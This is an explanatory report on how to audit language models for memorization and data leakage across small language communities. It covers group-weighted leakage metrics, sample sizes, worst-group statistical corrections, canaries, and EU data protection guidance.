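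Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences and collected more than 300 hours of speech in about ten days. It built speech recognition software from the recordings, which it still controls. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and is meant to ensure that any use of the data benefits Māori.

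Such control works best for data that only the community holds. It cannot stop a developer from collecting Māori broadcasts that are already on the web, and a community of 300 may not have the staff to run a project like this. A community's financial loss is also hard to establish, because nobody outside the companies can calculate how much one small language adds to a model's value.

### Speakers who get poor output

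Speakers of small languages can suffer when a model memorizes too much or learns too little. Machine translation models for Brazil's Indigenous languages produced English Bible verses instead of translating the input. In the West African study, language-identification software classified between 25% and 66% of the sentences in GPT-4o mini's Fongbe texts as another language, depending on the task, though some may have been valid Fongbe that the software misclassified.

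Spelling errors can also change what a Fongbe text means, because accents mark the tone of each word. The word *kɔ* means "harvest" with a high tone and "build" with a low one. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which models often used the wrong accents or left them out.

Whether speakers notice an error depends on the direction of translation. A Fongbe speaker would quickly spot a wrong accent in a Fongbe text, but someone who writes in Apalaí and cannot read English cannot check the English version. An English-speaking doctor might suspect a Bible verse, but a more ordinary memorized sentence could pass for a translation.

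Tests have documented both the recited output and the errors, but the consequences are inferred. They would range from a spoiled poem to a wrong dose of medicine. Speakers have little redress, because a bad translation seldom violates anyone's rights and there may be no better translator to switch to.

Developers could avoid some of these failures by leaving small languages out until they have more data, but the speakers would then have no translator at all. Private training helps prevent memorization, but it reduces accuracy most for rare groups. A community might reasonably accept some risk of memorization in return for a model that works.

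Members of a small language community may disagree about whether their writing should be used to train AI. The European Writers' Council reports, based on a 2025 survey of its member organizations, that more than half of authors in the European book market do not want their books used this way. A model loses almost nothing if one English writer withdraws. But if ten people wrote all the text in a small language, in equal amounts, one withdrawal would remove a tenth of the model's material in that language.

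## How audits should weight small groups

The average leakage rate can be low even if one small group's data leaks at twenty times the rate of everyone else's. To detect this, an auditor has to take a large enough sample from each group and allow for the worst of many results being partly due to chance. If a developer calls a model anonymous, European regulators expect it to protect every individual, but they don't ask for results by group. Published audits mostly report averages.

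### Four ways to weight the same leaks

Suppose a model's training data consist of a million documents, 990,000 in one language and 10,000 in another. A tester who tried to extract every document verbatim could recover 0.1% of those in the first language (990) and 2% of those in the second (200).

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average over documents | 1,190 of 1,000,000 | 0.119% |
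| Equal-group mean | (0.1% + 2%) / 2 | 1.05% |
| Worst-group rate | The higher of 0.1% and 2% | 2% |

The average over documents weights every document equally and shows how much text leaks in total, but leakage in the small language barely affects it. If the developer prevented all 200 small-language leaks, the average would fall only to 0.099%. Adding another million large-language documents with the same leakage rate would lower it to 0.11% without protecting anyone.

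The equal-group mean weights both languages equally, so one small-language document counts as much as 99 large-language ones. Its main weakness is that it depends on how the auditor draws the groups. Splitting the large language into nine regional varieties, each with a rate of 0.1%, would lower the mean from 1.05% to 0.29%, even though the same documents would leak.

The worst-group rate is the upper limit on every group's rate, and good results in other groups cannot offset a bad one. But it does not measure what happens outside the worst group. The large language's rate could rise from 0.1% to 1.9%, exposing about 17,800 more documents, and the worst-group rate would still be 2%. A developer could also lower the worst-group rate by merging the small language and a larger one into a single group.

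In all of these figures, a leaked Bible verse counts the same as a leaked diagnosis. An auditor can instead weight leaks by severity, for example by counting harmless text as 0, a contact detail as 1 and a health detail as 100. Suppose the 200 small-language leaks are 195 Bible verses and five health details, while the 990 large-language leaks are 900 pieces of standard wording, 88 contact details and two health details. The small language then scores 500 and the large one 288. If a health detail counts as 10 instead, the large language scores higher, at 108 to 50.

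Weighting leaks by severity comes closest to what people care about, but the weights are a matter of judgement. The same detail may also do more harm in a small community, where readers can identify the person more easily. An auditor who uses severity weights should therefore consult the people affected and publish the number of leaks of each kind, so that others can apply different weights.

The most useful report would give each group's leak rate and the total number of leaks, and set a limit on the worst group's rate. Auditors can then use severity to help decide which leaks to fix first. An average that weights every group equally adds little.

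### How many documents to test

Few auditors can test every document. A random sample of 10,000 from this collection would contain about 100 small-language documents. The chance that none of the 100 is extractable is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

So the audit would find no small-language leaks 13% of the time. In most other cases it would find only a few, among about ten from the large language, and an auditor who looked only at the total would notice nothing unusual.

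Finding no leaks in a small sample is weak evidence of safety. If a test of *n* documents finds none, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Small-language documents tested, with no leaks | Highest plausible rate | Random sample needed to include that many |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 100,000 |
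| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |

Sampling the languages separately takes much less work. With 3,000 documents from each, the auditor can estimate both rates, and can still calculate the overall average by weighting them 99% and 1%.

The formula assumes that every document is independent evidence, but documents from the same source tend to leak together. Suppose the 3,000 documents come from 30 sources, with 100 from each, and the results for documents from the same source have a correlation of 0.1. The standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The sample is equivalent to only about 275 independent documents, so finding no leaks rules out only leak rates above about 1.1%. An audit of a language with few independent sources should therefore report both the number of sources and the number of documents.

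If a language has only 200 documents, the auditor can test them all. This removes the sampling error for that model and that test, but the results are weaker evidence about the next model trained in the same way. Even if each document had an independent 1% chance of becoming extractable in each training run, about 13% of runs would produce a model from which none of the 200 could be extracted.

Membership inference also requires unseen documents from each group. With only 100, a single false positive is a rate of 1%, so the auditor can't measure how well the attack works at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The auditor should set the threshold on the group's own documents, because a threshold set mainly on English may produce far more or fewer false positives in another language. Suleymanov and colleagues adapted their main attack this way, comparing each record only with others from its own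 subgroup.

### The worst of many groups

Suppose an auditor tests 300 documents from each of 100 groups, and every group has a true leakage rate of 1%. The average group will have three leaks, but by chance some will have none and others six or seven. The worst group will have about eight on average, or 2.7%. An auditor who published that figure alone would wrongly suggest that one group leaks nearly three times as much as the rest.

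Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarizing how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest results. All six exaggerated the true differences on average. They studied measures such as accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to leakage rates and to the gap Suleymanov and colleagues recommend, which is the highest subgroup's membership inference risk minus the lowest's. In the example with 100 groups, the lowest rate would almost certainly be zero, so the gap would be about 2.7 percentage points even though the groups do not differ.

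The smallest groups have the noisiest results, so they are the most likely to come out worst by chance. This noise can make it look as if models memorize minorities more. Leaving small groups out is a poor solution because, as Lum and colleagues point out, it may marginalize them further.

There are several better corrections:

- *Test again.* The auditor tests new documents from the worst group and reports the second result. If the group's true rate is 1%, the second result will usually be close to 1%. If a group has few documents, the auditor can set half aside for this purpose before starting.
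- *Require stronger evidence.* To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100 groups below 5%, the auditor can allow each group a chance of only 0.05%. A group then needs 11 leaks in 300 documents before the auditor concludes that its rate is above 1%. The drawback is that a group with a true rate of 2.7% would reach 11 only about one time in five. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a method by Cherian and Candès that repeatedly resamples the data to calculate bounds for many groups at once.
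- *Subtract the expected noise.* This shows whether the groups differ at all, though it does not identify the worst one.

For the last correction, Lum and colleagues use

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k-\bar Y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat\sigma_k^2$$

where *K* is the number of groups, *Y_k* is the measured rate of group *k*, and *σ̂_k* is its estimated sampling error. The first term is the variance of the measured rates, and the second is the part that chance should produce. In the example, chance alone gives the rates a standard deviation of about 0.57 percentage points. The two terms should roughly cancel out, which correctly suggests that the groups are alike.

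A common way to put a margin of error on such a result is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data and repeats the calculation. But resampling adds a second round of noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy and found that the 95% intervals never contained the true variance when they corrected only for the original noise, but contained it more than 99% of the time when they corrected for both rounds. They also tested a classifier trained on the Adult income data. Its true-positive rates appeared to differ clearly across races and age groups, but after the double correction they could not rule out that there was no difference.

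Requiring strong evidence of a problem gives developers a reason to test small groups as little as possible, because an auditor can prove little with ten documents from a group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* proposes fairness measures based on hypothesis tests and finds that they encourage developers to collect more data. A leakage audit could create the same incentive by requiring the developer to show that each group's leakage rate is below a limit.

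Such a rule must allow for a few leaks. If 100 groups each had a true rate of 0.01%, testing 3,000 documents from each would turn up about 30 leaks in total. A rule that allowed none would fail almost every model, including many with rates far below a limit of 0.1%.

### Privacy: each person

A privacy audit should count people as well as documents. Suppose one person wrote 50 of the small-language documents, and each has an independent 2% chance of being extractable. The chance that at least one is extractable is 64%, compared with 5% for someone who wrote 50 documents in the large language.

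Even the worst-group rate is an average over the people in that group. EU law sets a stricter standard for models that developers describe as anonymous, a claim they have reason to make because the General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out the conditions in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model, directly from its parameters or through queries, must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough if one person remains exposed.

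The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) take the same approach to datasets. People in a dataset need not be equally well protected, but the likelihood of identifying each of them must be insignificant. An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person, provided the attacker has some way of knowing that it worked. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attack infers one employee's salary correctly but gives no indication of which employee, so it doesn't count. This requirement is similar to the argument for measuring membership inference at a low false-positive rate. The guidelines are still a draft and were open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

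The draft also describes a test much like counterfactual memorization. The tester compares what an attacker can infer about a person from versions of the data produced with and without that person's records. Because the second version excludes everything about the person, no copies remain to obscure the person's influence. For a large model, though, testing every person this way would require an impossible number of training runs.

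A random sample cannot show that every person is safe. If auditors find no leaks in 3,000 of the 10,000 small-language documents, several of the other 7,000 could still be extractable. Auditors should also search for the most exposed people, starting with records that are unusual or have many copies. They should report this search separately, because including its results would overstate the group's leak rate.

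In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, similarly lists rare or outlying data among the signs that a developer should test a model with attacks. One example is a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' location, medical history and habits. Some areas have few patients in the data, which the CNIL considers reason enough to test the model.

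The CNIL says that rare data and duplicated data both tend to be "memorised first". Both claims can be true if they refer to different measures, since membership inference works best on rare records and verbatim extraction works best on duplicated ones. The CNIL suggests removing or aggregating rare data, but this is risky. It could erase a small group from the training data, and the onion study found that removing the most exposed records can expose others.

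The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping (2026) support weighting by severity. The EDPB recommends giving more weight to sensitive or private data when deciding whether a developer's interests outweigh people's rights. It also expects developers to test whether anyone can extract special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin. These weights depend on the type of data, so they do not automatically give more protection to small groups. But one suggested safeguard is to exclude publications that could put particular people or groups at risk of abuse.

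### Likeness: each recognizable person

When auditing likeness, the auditor should count the people whose face or voice a model can imitate recognizably. Counting images or recordings would give the most weight to celebrities, who have the most of them. An average over people can also mislead, because a low overall rate does not help the few people the model imitates well.

An auditor should generate many images of each person, since a model may produce a good likeness only occasionally. If one image in 100 is recognizable, the auditor needs about 300 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one recognizable image. Some resemblance will occur by chance, so the auditor should compare the results with images generated for invented names. People who know the person should help judge the images, especially for groups where face-recognition software is less reliable.

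Ordinary image models are poor at imitating people with few photographs online, so auditing only the ordinary model would make small groups look safe. If users can fine-tune the model or upload a reference photograph, the auditor should also test it with those features. These tests require volunteers, because collecting photographs or recordings of private people without their consent would create a new privacy problem.

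The EDPB's guidance is more specific about voices. According to its opinion on AI models, a model fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic that person's voice cannot be anonymous. In an example from its draft on web scraping, an organization that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator can't rely on its own legitimate interest as the legal basis if it takes no extra measures to protect the recordings or prevent misuse. Both examples protect a singer with 500 listeners as much as a star, but neither specifies how to test for a likeness.

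### Copying: each work and rights holder

Copyright protects particular works, so an auditor should count works instead of documents. This can reverse the comparison between groups. Suppose the 10,000 small-language documents come from 2,000 works, and all 200 extractable ones are pages of the same Bible translation. Then one work in 2,000 is extractable, or 0.05%. If the large-language documents come from 500,000 works, and the 990 extractable ones come from 600 of them, the rate is 0.12%.

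| | Small language | Large language |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable documents | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 990 of 990,000 (0.1%) |
| Works with extractable text | 1 of 2,000 (0.05%) | 600 of 500,000 (0.12%) |

Counted by document, the small language's rate is 20 times that of the large one, but counted by work, it is less than half. Neither rate shows how much of each work a model can reproduce. The auditor should report that too, because reproducing one line from each of 600 novels is very different from reproducing one whole translation.

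The auditor should also count rights holders, because the same number of copied works can affect one publisher or hundreds of authors. A small genre may have only a handful of rights holders, and a model that copies ten albums could affect most of them. The auditor could rate severity by how far the copy replaces sales of the original, but this would give little weight to works that earn almost nothing. Traditional songs may have no owner, so an audit that counts only rights holders would leave them out.

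Authors cannot learn from a random sample of works whether a model copies their own book. Developers could let them request tests of their works, which would especially help those who cannot afford to investigate. These results should stay separate from those from the random sample, since people are more likely to request a test if they already suspect copying.

### What audits disclose by group

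The EDPB's opinion lists documents that authorities should ideally check when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. They include measures of how likely re-identification is, reports on who tested the model and how, and the test results. The developer should also describe the protective measures for each source of training data. The list does not include results broken down by language, ethnicity or community. It applies only to claims of anonymity, and the EDPB describes its list of things to evaluate as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

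The CNIL's guidance comes closer to a breakdown because it lets developers estimate the likelihood of extraction separately for each type of data. In one example, a hospital fine-tunes a language model on medical reports, and simple queries extract personal data from the public text used earlier in training. The hospital can then assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or run harder attacks to find out. A developer could use the same approach for languages, but the CNIL does not require it.

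The MADLAD-400 test sampled each language separately, but the VaultGemma test did not compare languages. Membership inference research tends to report averages. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) improves the estimation of average memorization across a population. It calls differences between subgroups crucial to understand but leaves them to future work.

Shared software could make these tests easier. The CNIL's *PANAME* describes a library, at least partly open-source, that French public bodies and researchers are developing to standardize privacy tests of AI models. If it accepted group labels, calculating results by group would take little extra work, though someone would still have to collect enough text from each group. The library should also support several attacks, because Wang and colleagues found that different attacks identify different records.

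### Choosing groups

The auditor should choose the groups before seeing any results, because it is easy to hide a problem by choosing them afterwards. For text, language is a natural starting point, followed by dialect, genre and source. Grouping documents by how many copies and similar neighbours they have is also useful, because these counts affect memorization more directly than the amount of training text in a language.

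Combining many characteristics quickly produces tiny groups. Lum and colleagues found that, among the 48,842 records in the Adult income data, some combinations of race and gender contained fewer than 50 people. Many combinations of race and ten-year age band contained only one person.

Pooling similar groups gives a larger sample but can hide the group with the highest memorization rate. Suppose an auditor pools equal samples from ten small languages and finds a rate of 0.1%. All ten could have a rate of 0.1%, or one could have a rate of 1% and the others zero. The auditor should therefore also publish the result for each language, with its wide margin of error.

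Wrong labels can also hide a problem. Suppose language-identification software labels 1% of the large-language documents as the small language and misses 10% of the real small-language documents. The group labelled as the small language then contains 9,900 wrong documents and 9,000 right ones. If the errors are unrelated to leakage, about 190 of these 18,900 documents are extractable, so the measured rate is 1% instead of 2%. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) analyses this kind of error for fairness measures and proposes ways to estimate its plausible size. Having a speaker of the small language check a few hundred labels would also help.

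### Comparable tests and canaries

The gap between 0.1% and 2% is meaningful only if the test was equally hard in both languages. This requires matching prompts and endings by amount of text instead of tokens, and testing unseen passages in each language for comparison. If the model completes 1.5% of unseen passages in the small language, most of the 2% probably reflects predictable text rather than memorization.

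Canaries avoid some of these problems. Before training, a developer can write short notices in each language, put a random nine-digit number in each notice, and add half of the notices to the training data. The other half provide the unseen examples that small languages often lack. The numbers are equally unpredictable in every language and usually split into tokens the same way if the languages use the same set of numerals.

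The notices should be as similar as possible across groups, like the emails in which Wei and colleagues changed only the area code. Translations of the same notice would come closest across languages. The developer should also plant some canaries once and others ten or a hundred times, to measure the effects of rarity and repetition separately.

Too many canaries could distort the training data in a small language. If the language had a million words of text, three thousand notices of 100 words each would add 300,000 more and make up almost a quarter of the new total. Measuring exposure, which ranks the planted number among all possible ones, requires far fewer canaries than counting successful extractions. If a model has memorized none of a group's canaries, the average exposure of 50 of them has a standard error of only about 0.2, so even slight memorization would be noticeable.

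Only the developer can plant canaries before training, so outside auditors need its cooperation or have to test natural text. Canaries are also a poor measure of how well a model recites scripture or folk songs, so they should supplement tests on real documents.

### Risks of labelling groups

An auditor who reports results by ethnicity, religion or health needs to know who belongs to each group, and that list can be more dangerous than the leaks it helps to find. The GDPR generally prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notes that the EU's AI Act has specific rules for using such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. In January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor commented on a proposal to extend the legal basis for processing sensitive data, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint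 opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*. It's unclear whether a test for memorization would count as detecting bias.

Language labels are easier to obtain, since software can assign them from the text alone. But in a small community, a person's language may reveal their ethnicity, so these labels can be sensitive too.

Published results can also expose people. The EDPB's draft on anonymisation gives the example of a company that reports paying six engineers a total of €550,000. An internal report shows that five of them together earn €480,000, so anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Similarly, suppose a clinic reports that an attack identified 12 patients in total and 11 outside a certain village. If the data include only one patient from that village, anyone who knows this can tell that the attack identified that patient.

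Withholding results for small groups would prevent this but could hide the worst leaks. One compromise is to publish a range and give the exact figures to a regulator or someone the community trusts. Another is to add random noise to the number of leaks. With differential privacy at ε = 1, and at most one document per person, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 leaks. That hardly matters if an audit finds 60 leaks in 3,000 documents, but it could easily hide two leaks in 100.

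A community that holds its own texts, as Te Hiku Media does in New Zealand, could run the extraction tests itself if it had access to the model. It could then look for leaks without giving a developer or an outside auditor a list of its members.
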